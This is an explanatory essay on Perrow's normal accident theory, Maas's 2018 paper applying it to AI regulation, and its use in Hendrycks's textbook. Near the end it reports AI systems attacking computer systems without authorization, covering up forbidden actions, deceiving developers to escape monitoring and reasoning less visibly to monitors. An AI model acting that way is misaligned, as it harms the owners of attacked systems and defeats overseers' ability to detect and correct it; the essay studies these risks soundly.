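# Maas's "Regulating for Normal AI Accidents" and the Use of Perrow's Theory in AI Governance

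## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Normal accident theory is an explanation, from organizational sociology, of why some technologies have serious accidents even when careful people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow began it with a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999), which covers nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, ships, dams and weapons. Perrow argued that two properties of a system matter more than the quality of its staff. If the parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and trouble in one part spreads before anyone can contain it, sooner or later several small failures will combine into a large one. He called the result a normal accident, or system accident.

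### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor, which has two loops of water. The first carries heat from the core to the second and runs under enough pressure that its water doesn't boil. Water in the second loop turns to steam, which drives the turbine. When the second loop stops, it no longer removes the core's heat.

On March 28, 1979, the second loop stopped. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow blamed a faulty valve that probably let water into the loop's purification equipment. According to a course *Book Review* from Ohio University, which retells the accident chapter of Perrow's book, emergency pumps came on to replace the lost flow, but they were pumping against two valves that maintenance staff had shut two days earlier and not reopened. A repair tag hung over one of the two indicator lights,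 and eight minutes passed before anyone discovered the problem.

Pressure in the core loop rose. Control rods went in and stopped the chain reaction, but the fuel kept giving off heat, as it does for days after a shutdown. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure and should have closed once the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed, because its light showed only that a signal to close had gone out. All of this took thirteen seconds. Over the next 140 minutes, 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of what the reactor held, escaped through the valve.

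Injection pumps then began supplying the core with cold water it needed, but the operators cut them back to about half because water was rising in the pressurizer. This tank normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. If it fills with water, the cushion disappears, and shocks from pumps and valves can break pipes. The operators had been trained to prevent this. The level was rising, even though the core was short of water, because coolant in the core had turned to steam and was pushing water up into the tank.

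More than half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow credited the insight that saved the rest to someone who came into the control room about two hours into the accident. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel rods later exploded in the reactor building, producing about half the pressure the building could withstand.

Nobody saw that the core was losing water, because no instrument measured the water level there. Low pressure pointed to a leak, but the rising water level in the tank pointed to too much water, and the panel light wrongly indicated that the leaking valve was closed. Readings from a drain pipe next to the valve could have revealed the leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so they were inconclusive. So many alarms were sounding that the operators turned some off, and the computer printout ran up to an hour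 and a half late. When a pressure spike appeared, the operators took it for an instrument fault, which was reasonable because other instruments had been giving false readings.

The presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow replied that they had done what their training required, and he had good evidence. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back injection in the same way in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, then wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The company did not act on the memo before the Three Mile Island accident, partly because other experts there also feared a full pressurizer. It sent out the new instruction after the accident, but several months later the instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the company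 moved back toward the old one.

But Davis-Besse also counts against Perrow. Engineers had described this accident in writing before it happened, which makes it hard to call unforeseeable. Perrow answered that warnings stand out only in hindsight, because American utilities were sending the nuclear regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. This is a fair defense of the operators but a weaker one of the manufacturer, which already had the relevant memo.

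### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The opposite is a system with linear interactions, whose parts affect each other in the expected order of production, or at least in plain view. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow gave the example of a crane about to drop its load on a boiler. He did not count this unplanned interaction as complex, because the crane operator can see exactly what will happen.

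A tanker accident in the same book does count as a normal accident. The *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans, which happened to gash the ship where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past the packing around a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The ship's design did not connect the tank to the engine, but they were close enough to interact. Complexity also comes from feedback loops, parts that serve several functions, and instruments that measure something indirectly, like the valve light at Three Mile Island. Advanced technology is neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity. Perrow called the manufacture of fighter planes linear and universities complex, and he stressed that the great majority of interactions are linear even in the most complex systems.

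Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts, so that what happens in one quickly affects the next. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method achieves the goal. Spare supplies and staff are scarce, and a backup exists only if a designer thought of it beforehand. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators, which pass the core's heat to the second loop, could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow noted that in two designs by other firms, this took fifteen minutes in one and thirty in the other.

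Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart and placed whole industries on it. Four of his entries, one from each corner:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Railway | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Ordinary manufacturing | University |

Trains run in a fixed order on fixed track, so a blockage soon holds up other trains, but the cause is easy to understand. An assembly line is just as easy to follow, and it can stop for an hour without disaster. In a university, students, departments and funders affect each other in ways administrators can't predict, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a committee can reverse a bad decision. Only the nuclear plant has hidden interactions and leaves operators no time to work them out.

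The chart is the most criticized part of the theory. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that it places commercial aircraft in the dangerous corner, though they rarely crash, and mining well away from it, though mining has killed many people. Perrow can answer this objection because the chart is about one kind of accident, and he attributed mining deaths mostly to another. Their other objections are harder to answer. They quote a footnote in which Perrow conceded that he may have placed systems partly from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. To the extent that he did, the systems' positions on the chart cannot also be evidence that complexity and coupling cause such accidents. They also object to giving a whole industry one position, since engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled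 a design will be, and the boil-dry times above support this objection.

### Inevitable but rare

In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in a sequence that somebody could have foreseen. When one section of a dam gives way, for example, it can quickly take others with it, but engineers can understand the sequence. Several failures in a row make a normal accident only if they interact in a way that nobody expected and that the people in charge cannot understand in time to act.

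Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow put most famous disasters in this category. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) wrote that the Bhopal gas leak of 1984 and the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because managers had ignored warnings or run the plants badly. He reserved the term for cases where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system still fails. Three Mile Island fits that description poorly, since Perrow had written in the 2001 entry that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard. He maintained that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had, but one accident at a badly run plant cannot establish that.

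By "normal", Perrow means inevitable, not frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. Suppose a plant has a one-in-1,000 chance of a normal accident each year. A single plant will probably never have one, but a hundred such plants running for thirty years would have about three. Any accident with a probability above zero is inevitable in this sense, so calling normal accidents inevitable adds little. Perrow's main claim is that some of the risk lies in the structure of the system, so training, quality control and experience can make normal accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them.

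### The centralization dilemma

Could a better organization cope? Perrow's argument that it could not goes as follows.

1. In an interactively complex system, small failures combine in ways that no manual covers. Only the people working with the equipment can notice the odd signs and make sense of them, so they need the freedom to depart from the manual.
2. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads too fast for discussion, and a wrong move in one place upsets parts that the operator there cannot see. Only the top of the organization has a view of the whole. The response has to come from there, or from procedures written in advance, and operators have to carry it out without question.
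3. The same operators cannot be free to disregard the procedure and also bound to obey it.
4. A system with both properties therefore needs two forms of organization that exclude each other.

Systems in the other quadrants of the chart don't have this problem. A railway can centralize decisions, a university can leave them to its departments, and a factory can do either.

Both central control and discretion failed at Three Mile Island. The rule against filling the pressurizer, a form of central control, was wrong for a situation its writers had not foreseen. A supervisor used discretion in deciding to vent radioactive gas, which almost triggered an evacuation.

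The argument depends on its third premise, which Perrow hedged. "We could not find a way to have both," he wrote in the book, and in the encyclopedia entry he called the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible." His failure to find a way leaves open the possibility of an organization that runs on central rules in ordinary times and hands authority to the control room in an emergency. But someone must first recognize which kind of emergency it is. A member of the presidential commission observed that the operators had to decide whether to cut back injection before they could know that cutting it back was wrong.

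### Why backups can fail to help

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, which means adding duplicate parts or checks so that one can take over when another fails. How much this helps depends on whether the duplicates fail independently. Suppose two parts each fail once in 100 uses. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses (1/100 × 1/100). But if half of each part's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a bad batch of seals, both fail together about once in 200 uses, fifty times as often. Engineers call a failure of this kind a common-mode failure. Adding a third identical part barely changes the figure, because the shared cause disables it too.

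The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, had two rubber rings sealing each joint of its booster rockets. Leveson and colleagues recount that the first ring's failure led the second to fail, and that confidence in the second had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. Perrow did not class *Challenger* as a normal accident, but it still shows the limits of backups. Extra parts also create extra interactions. On one of the Ranger moon probes, a short circuit in a safety device drained the power supply before the craft arrived. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island was also a safety measure, which the plant had added after an earlier failure of the same valve.

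Leveson and colleagues accept nearly all of this but reject the conclusion Perrow drew from it. They argue that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can often remove the hazard instead, which may also make the design simpler. If they are right, there is a strong argument against adding more and more backups, but that argument does not show that every safety measure adds complexity.

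### What to abandon, restrict and tolerate

Perrow ended the book by sorting technologies into three classes for policy. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because their inevitable risks outweigh any reasonable benefit. In the book's closing lines, which CAIDA's *normal accidents* page reproduces, he words this advice as "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities." He would restrict recombinant DNA work (the splicing of genes from one organism into another) and some marine transport, because society either cannot do without them or stands to gain a great deal from them, but should reduce their risks. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, aircraft and mining, since they already correct themselves to some degree and modest effort would make them safer.

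Perrow based this ranking not only on complexity and coupling but also on how many people an accident could kill and who they would be. He gave most weight to bystanders and future generations, who never agreed to the risk. He admitted that this weighting was "impressionistic," and a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* found his treatment of the economic costs vague. A reader can accept his whole theory of accidents and still support keeping nuclear power if they judge the alternatives to be worse. By 2001 Perrow acknowledged that engineers might eventually find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. He still wanted some risky systems shut down, and for others he proposed smaller plants, looser coupling, sites away from cities, and rules that make operators pay the full cost of their accidents.

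### High reliability organizations

The main rival view comes from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers, who studied organizations that run hazardous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high reliability organizations and credited their safety record to culture and structure: technical skill, a high priority on safety, close attention to small problems, and a habit of learning from them. In their account, people on the front line may work around a rule in a crisis, which contradicts Perrow's third premise. If they are right, a society could keep some of the technologies Perrow wanted to abandon, provided it ran them this way. The evidence is hard to interpret because a long run without disaster may come from good organization or from luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against accidents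 and near misses in the American nuclear forces and, by Perrow's account, found the high reliability view inadequate.

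## Maas's 2018 paper on regulating AI accidents

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI systems that companies and governments were already using. He wrote the paper at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty for AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society held in New Orleans that February. He argued that many of these systems are complex and tightly coupled, so regulators should expect serious accidents that nobody can foresee in detail. He ran no experiments and did not investigate any AI accident closely, so his argument depends on how well Perrow's categories fit AI.

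Maas thought regulators had the wrong examples of AI accidents in mind. Most people pictured a factory robot or self-driving car injuring someone, or a chatbot producing nonsense or abuse. Such failures are usually obvious and local. He warned that anyone who took them as typical would misunderstand how errors spread through networks of opaque systems, and would underestimate how often this happens and how much damage it does. He distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse of AI and from harmful effects of its intended use, such as unemployment.

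### The four premises

Maas's first premise is that AI systems are complex and opaque. A system is opaque when it is hard to see or explain why it produced a given output. Opacity is worst in machine learning, where a system learns its behavior from data and nobody writes the rules down. Developers cannot anticipate every situation the system will meet or test them all in simulation. There are also ordinary programming errors, and Maas cites an estimate of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines of code. After a failure, operators may not know whether the cause was a sensor, the training data, a virus or an attacker's input. Maas calls this a common-mode failure, though that term refers to a shared fault and he is describing a problem of diagnosis.

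Opacity also makes it hard to learn from near misses. When two aircraft pass too close, the near miss is obvious, and the accident at Davis-Besse gave a recognizable warning before Three Mile Island. With some AI systems, Maas wrote, it may be unclear what sign a near miss would leave. There may be few warnings before a serious accident, and a system's good record may be a poor guide to how badly it can eventually fail.

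The second premise is that AI systems are tightly coupled and fast. Trading programs, for example, react to each other's orders far faster than a person can follow, while the operators at Three Mile Island had minutes. Maas therefore doubted that a person supervising a system could always stop an error in time. He also repeated Perrow's warning about safety devices. Self-monitoring software, automatic shutdowns and tripwires (checks that react to forbidden behavior) are extra parts, which can fail unnoticed or interact with the rest of the system in unexpected ways.

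Safety devices can also make people careless. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it. It weakens the most common safeguard, a human in the loop who must approve the system's action before it takes effect. Someone who has approved a thousand correct requests may approve the next one out of habit. Maas's example is the Patriot air defense system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

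Third, the people who build and run AI have aims besides safety. A developer close to a deadline has a reason not to report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident secret because the details would reveal how its system works. Operators want automation for speed, but they also want loosely connected parts and local discretion to respond flexibly to errors. Some products are risky by design. Maas mentions AI for penetration testing, in which a company attacks its own computers to find weaknesses. The AI is useful because it finds unintuitive attacks and tries them quickly.

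The fourth premise is that competition makes all of this worse, most of all in military use. On a battlefield, systems work with incomplete and unreliable data, react even faster, and face opponents who try to hack or deceive them. Competing systems could trigger each other and escalate a conflict before anyone intervened. Maas calls this a "flash war," after the flash crashes caused by trading programs. Racing to deploy first also pushes governments and companies toward poorly tested systems, even when their leaders want to be careful.

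Maas allowed two exceptions. Algorithms that advise on criminal sentences can be badly biased, but courts act on their advice slowly, which gives people time to notice errors. In healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, everyone involved wants the system to work safely, so rivals may still share lessons. Neither exception is very reliable. A judge with plenty of time can still trust the algorithm out of habit, and a biased algorithm can harm thousands of people one case at a time without a sudden accident. A shared interest in safety also doesn't ensure that lessons spread, as when the Davis-Besse memo did not reach Three Mile Island.

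The third and fourth premises also fit Perrow's theory less well than Maas suggests. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems in AI safety, points out that Perrow blamed *Challenger* on management and did not class it as a normal accident. Maas lists *Challenger* among the accidents the theory explains, and cites the 1984 edition of Perrow's book, published two years before the shuttle broke apart. Secrecy, deadlines and racing are also failures of management, or of the incentives that managers face. They are good reasons to expect more AI accidents, but they don't show that those accidents are inevitable, and better rules could prevent some of them.

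### What Maas recommends

Maas wrote that nobody has a clear answer to how to prevent normal accidents, and he called his own proposals "largely speculative." That is accurate, since he gives no evidence that any of them has worked for AI. His one reason for optimism is that AI is easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant, so its users can choose how tightly to couple it to other things. He presents the proposals in a single paragraph and does not match them to his premises, but most of them match fairly easily:

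| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Do not rely on a human in the loop alone | Speed and automation bias |
| Reduce coupling or opacity wherever possible | Complexity, opacity and tight coupling |
| Limit autonomy or speed outside the intended setting | Unfamiliar conditions and fast-spreading errors |
| Exchange incident reports and good practice | Aims that compete with safety |
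| Keep deployed architectures diverse | Flash crashes and shared faults |
| Support research on explainable AI and AI safety | Opacity |

Maas objects to relying on a human in the loop partly on grounds of fairness. He borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher M. C. Elish for a person who absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. Someone who must approve decisions too fast or too obscure to check has responsibility without real control. If Perrow was right about Three Mile Island, the presidential commission treated the plant's operators as a moral crumple zone. Maas adds that the person in the loop can introduce new errors.

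Maas appeals to the precautionary principle to justify acting before accidents happen. In its usual form, the principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. He describes it as an emerging principle of international law that suits risks that are uncertain but likely. The principle gives regulators a reason to write rules before a disaster, but it is much less useful for choosing those rules. Maas does not say whether he means a weak version, which merely permits regulation, or a strong version, which forbids a technology until its developer has shown that it is safe.

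### An illustration: a trading program

This invented case shows how the recommendations would work together. An investment firm has an AI program that sends 100 orders a second, each for $10,000 of shares. A faulty data feed shows one company's shares at half their real price, and the program starts buying them. If a trader needs 30 seconds to notice and stop the program, the firm will have bought $30 million of the shares, and rival programs may have reacted to the purchases.

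No person can approve 100 orders a second, so a human in the loop is useless here. Instead, the firm sets a trade limit that stops the program once it has bought $2 million of any share within a minute. The program now stops after two seconds. The firm also delays each order by half a second while a separate check compares the price with a second data feed. The check could catch even the first order, unless both feeds get their prices from the same faulty source. On days when prices move more than they ever did in the training data, the firm cuts the limit to $200,000 because the program is then outside its intended setting.

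The trade limit also helps with near misses. Each time the limit stops the program, the firm has a dated record of something going wrong, which it can investigate and report. Maas feared that AI near misses would leave no recognizable sign, but a simple limit can create one without anyone having to explain the program's reasoning.

But the limit creates a new interaction. If every firm uses the same program and the same limit, one bad data feed can halt all of them at once. Sellers then find no buyers, and the price collapses. Diverse programs make this less likely, but they also react to each other in more varied ways, which makes the market harder to predict. Maas doesn't discuss this conflict between diversity and simplicity. Someone also has to decide when to restart a halted program, and after ten harmless stops, that person may restart it without checking for a problem.

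### Whether slower systems are worth having

Companies often adopt AI because it is fast, so reducing coupling could remove the reason for using it. Maas partly concedes this, saying designers cannot remove the risk of normal accidents without giving up many of AI's benefits. He calls for research on where they can add slack without losing performance.

How much a firm loses when coupling is loosened depends on the measure. In the illustration, the trade limit costs the firm almost nothing on an ordinary day, but a half-second delay would ruin a business that depends on being a few milliseconds ahead of its rivals. For a sentencing algorithm, a delay of a day would hardly matter. So there are probably many ways to loosen coupling that do little harm, and regulators could start with those.

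Maas worried most about the hard cases. Under competition, whoever slows down first loses, so few will do it voluntarily. A financial regulator can solve this by imposing the same delay on every firm in its market, but no regulator has that power over rival armies. Their countries would need an agreement that each side could check, and it is difficult to verify how fast another country's software is allowed to act.

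### Opacity and interactive complexity

More seriously, Maas treats opacity as equivalent to Perrow's interactive complexity. He defines complex systems as ones with many interlocking parts, "black-boxed" processing units or hidden interactions, so a single opaque component could make a system complex. His conclusion refers to "tightly coupled, opaque systems," a phrase that leaves out complexity.

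Interactive complexity is a property of a whole system, but opacity can belong to a single part. A spam filter that only moves messages into a folder may be completely opaque, but it has little to interact with. The valves and pumps at Three Mile Island were each easy to understand, yet they interacted in a way that confused the operators.

Maas has two possible replies. The first is that Perrow's definition also requires that operators cannot see or quickly understand the interactions, and an opaque part makes this more likely. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) takes roughly this view. It defines normal accidents by the operators' inability to comprehend events, and concludes that giving AI components a larger role will lead to more such accidents. This reply works well when the model is connected to many other things, as in the trading example, but opacity doesn't make an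 isolated model interactively complex.

The other reply is that a neural network is itself a system of many interacting parts. But a normal accident begins with several small failures, and when a network misclassifies a truck as sky, every unit inside it may have computed correctly. Viewed from outside, the network is one component that gave a wrong output, so a crash that follows directly looks more like a component failure accident than a normal accident.

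If the danger comes from one opaque model, better testing, a better model or an explanation of its behavior could remove much of it. But if the danger comes from interactions between models, regulators could understand every model on a market and still fail to predict how the models will affect each other. Maas's arguments about networks and competition support the concern about interactions, and they are stronger than his argument from black boxes.

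### How far interpretability has come

In 2018 Maas described research on explaining machine learning as still in its infancy. The field, now usually called interpretability, has since grown large, but it has not made AI models transparent. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team at the AI company Anthropic used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, but over the past year moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully understanding these mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better. Anthropic uses these tools in monitors for its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering,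 as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Some researchers are more hopeful about the original goal. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons, the small computing units in a network, are easier to describe and predict than the field had assumed. After describing individual neurons, researchers would still need to explain what billions of them do together.

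A wrong explanation can also be worse than none, because it could mislead an operator as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random settings. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

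One kind of opacity may be getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes this check less useful.

### Which incidents developers must report

In 2018, Maas recommended that companies share incident reports with each other. Some companies must now file such reports, but with governments. The EU's AI Act has two reporting requirements. According to the certification company AI CERTs, Article 73 covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers those with general-purpose models. The Article 55 requirement took effect in August 2025 and applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as a systemic risk.

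The duty for high-risk systems will probably have little effect for some time, because the EU has postponed most of the rules for them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the start date for high-risk systems on the Act's own list, which includes systems for employment and education, has moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of August 2, 2028. The Act does not apply to systems built only for military use, where Maas expected the worst accidents.

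California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Unlike the AI Act, which defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, SB 53 also covers some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

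Gailmard, Spence and colleagues want to go further. They argue that many risks of advanced models depend on context and appear only after release, so tests beforehand will miss them. They propose a system like those in healthcare and transportation, which would collect reports from users as well as developers. Companies also publish reports of some incidents. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* page links to an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Voluntary reports are useful, but the company chooses what goes into them, which is the problem in Maas's third premise.

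These reports can only cover what somebody notices. Maas worried about near misses that leave no recognizable sign, but he did not consider an AI system that removes the signs. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems without authorization and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

### The missing option of abandonment

Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power. Maas thinks many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power is, but all his recommendations assume, without explanation, that AI will stay in use.

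A reasonable explanation is that AI has thousands of uses, and it would make little sense to put a spam filter and an autonomous weapon in the same class. Perrow also judged technologies by how many people an accident could kill, and most AI applications in 2018 could not kill many. These are reasons not to give a single verdict on all of AI, but a regulator could still assess applications one by one and forbid those that combine high speed, hidden interactions and a large possible death toll. A strong version of the precautionary principle, which Maas invokes, would also support this.

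Maas came closer to this option a year later. *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) examined ways to prevent, channel or contain the military use of AI, and drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first two are that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The third, which again draws on normal accident theory, is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents, so he considers promises of "meaningful human control" over them "largely inadequate." This is a stronger position than in 2018, when he only advised regulators not to rely solely on a human in the loop.

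Normal accidents are less prominent in Maas's later work. The three main frameworks in *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, the doctoral dissertation he submitted in 2020, concern how new technology changes society, how AI could change international law, and how overlapping international institutions affect each other.

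## Perrow in Hendrycks's textbook and other AI safety writing

Maas wrote for regulators, but Perrow's normal accident theory also appears in a textbook for students, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The book explains the theory in a chapter on safety engineering, the discipline of finding and reducing hazards in technical systems. The first chapter, an overview of catastrophic risks, also cites Perrow, but in less detail.

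### The textbook's version of the theory

Hendrycks explains some simpler models of accidents before Perrow's. In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. He considers such models too simple for systems with many feedback loops and offers Perrow's theory as one alternative.

Hendrycks defines tight coupling as Perrow did, but he defines complexity more loosely, as a large number of interactions between components, which can make it infeasible to understand a system or predict all the ways it could fail. Perrow cared less about the number of interactions than about whether anyone planned them and can see them. A car factory has thousands of interactions, yet Perrow put ordinary manufacturing on the linear side of his chart.

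Hendrycks also softens the conclusion. He writes that since nobody can completely eliminate accidents in such systems, people should try to make them rarer and less severe. This is sensible and close to what Perrow wanted for aircraft and chemical plants. But Hendrycks leaves out that Perrow also wanted to abandon nuclear power. He even lists organizational culture among the factors the theory emphasizes, although culture is the main concern of Perrow's opponents.

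Hendrycks mentions color-coded wires and plugs that fit only the right socket as an example of reducing risk, and presents this as part of Perrow's theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), a version of the critique by Leveson and colleagues, uses the same example as an objection to the theory, as one of the simple remedies Perrow overlooked.

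### Redundancy as remedy and hazard

Earlier in the chapter, Hendrycks lists redundancy as one of eight principles of safe design. He suggests, for example, that an AI system facing a moral decision could consult a "moral parliament," in which simulated supporters of different moral theories negotiate and vote. The system would then not make an extreme choice on the basis of a single theory.

He also calculates how much risk would remain after three layers of defense: training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience," and having other AI systems monitor it. If each layer removes 90 percent of the remaining risk, the three leave one-thousandth of the original risk. That figure holds only if the layers fail independently, which is unlikely if a developer builds the monitoring systems from the same model they monitor.

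In discussing Perrow, Hendrycks warns that redundancy adds unplanned interactions, and that operators may receive contradictory instructions from two monitoring systems. Dulac and colleagues cite the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

After this warning, Hendrycks doesn't return to his calculation or explain how a designer can tell when another layer will help. A designer could reasonably start by asking what the new layer shares with the old ones and what it can do to the system. A monitor that only reads records probably creates fewer new interactions than one that can shut machines down.

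### Five practices of reliable organizations

Hendrycks then turns to high reliability organizations. His examples are air traffic control, aircraft carriers and, surprisingly, nuclear power plants, which were Perrow's main example of the opposite. He lists five practices that researchers credit for their safety and suggests how AI might help with each:

| Practice | What the organization does | How AI might help |
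|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Reports and studies mistakes and near misses | Detect anomalies, though not near misses |
| Reluctance to simplify | Looks for several explanations of an incident | Propose explanations and challenge them |
| Sensitivity to operations | Watches closely how the system is running | Combine information in real time |
| Commitment to resilience | Trains people to improvise | Create surprising situations for practice |
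| Under-specification of structures | Lets anyone raise an alarm, and experts decide | Send each problem to whoever can best solve it |

All five suggestions use AI as a tool to make an organization safer. Hendrycks says much less about organizations in which AI is the hazardous technology. Each tool would also add another component, so his warning about safety features applies to it.

He gives four reasons to doubt that other organizations can copy these practices. Operators in the model organizations have near-complete knowledge of their technology, which has hardly changed for decades. Safety is often part of their business, since an airline that crashed regularly would lose its passengers. Several of the systems are loosely coupled; air traffic controllers, for instance, schedule spare time between landings. Finally, leaving decisions to the person on the spot assumes that this person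 knows how the decision will affect the rest of the system.

Lack of knowledge is probably the most serious problem for AI companies, which don't fully understand their models and replace them often. Hendrycks says that organizations with new technologies cannot reproduce the conditions of the exemplary cases, but he does not apply this to AI.

On coupling, Dulac and colleagues point out that researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a crew could delay or divert flights in bad weather. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing, but could not order one. After a mistaken order to abort, the pilot usually has to make another approach. If these organizations were safe because they had such slack, their record supports Perrow. The evidence about wartime is weaker. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing wartime with peacetime, and one of their examples, the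 *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was a cruiser, not a carrier.

Hendrycks concludes that the dispute is unsettled because near misses fit both theories. Perrow's supporters can say that luck prevented a disaster, while his opponents can say that the safeguards worked. Investigators could make some progress by asking what kept each near miss from becoming a disaster. A planned safeguard would favor the high reliability view. The newcomer's insight that saved part of the core at Three Mile Island looks more like luck, which would favor Perrow's view.

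### Leveson's alternative: safety as control

The chapter then describes the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), developed by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst begins by stating constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Each level of the system, from lawmakers through managers to operators and machines, enforces constraints on the level below and needs feedback about whether they hold. Every controller, human or automatic, also needs an accurate model of what it controls. STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control, whether or not any part failed.

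Hendrycks, like Dulac and colleagues, illustrates this with the *Mars Polar Lander*, which crashed in 1999. Its software was supposed to turn off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors sent the same signal, so the software turned off the engines too early. Every part did what its designers intended. Perrow's definition of a normal accident begins with failures, so it doesn't cover this case.

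Dulac and colleagues also describe a water contamination accident in Walkerton, Ontario, in which about 2,400 people fell ill and seven died. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the ministries, so officials lost the feedback they needed to protect the water supply. A reporting rule could have restored that feedback, which makes this diagnosis more hopeful than calling the event a normal accident.

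They argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because engineers can limit harm without predicting every accident. For example, shipbuilders provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship. They also claim that simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals as complex, tightly coupled ones. If so, Perrow's case for abandoning whole technologies is much weaker. But they give no figures to show how often this is possible, and they admit that engineers choose tightly coupled designs because they are more efficient.

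STAMP could help an AI regulator because it shows that a rule should contain a constraint, someone to enforce it, and feedback. But it requires an accurate model of the system being controlled, which is hard to get for an opaque neural network. Hendrycks explains the method but does not use it to analyze an AI system.

Hendrycks applies design principles and layered defenses directly to AI models, but he only reports Perrow's normal accident theory and never says whether any AI system is tightly coupled. He makes the more general claim that AI and the organizations that run it form a complex system together, so methods from rockets or power plants may not carry over. In one scenario, competition leads a company to spend less on security, a powerful AI leaks, and someone uses it to release a pathogen. The scenario is plausible, but it is the opposite of a normal accident because it is a short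 chain of events that anyone could foresee.

### AI on Perrow's chart

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart. They put the AI of the time with the complex but loosely coupled systems, such as universities, because few systems yet fed one model's output into another. They put future AI with the complex and tightly coupled systems, such as nuclear plants. This is inconsistent with their introduction, where they say that AI already meets Perrow's criteria exactly.

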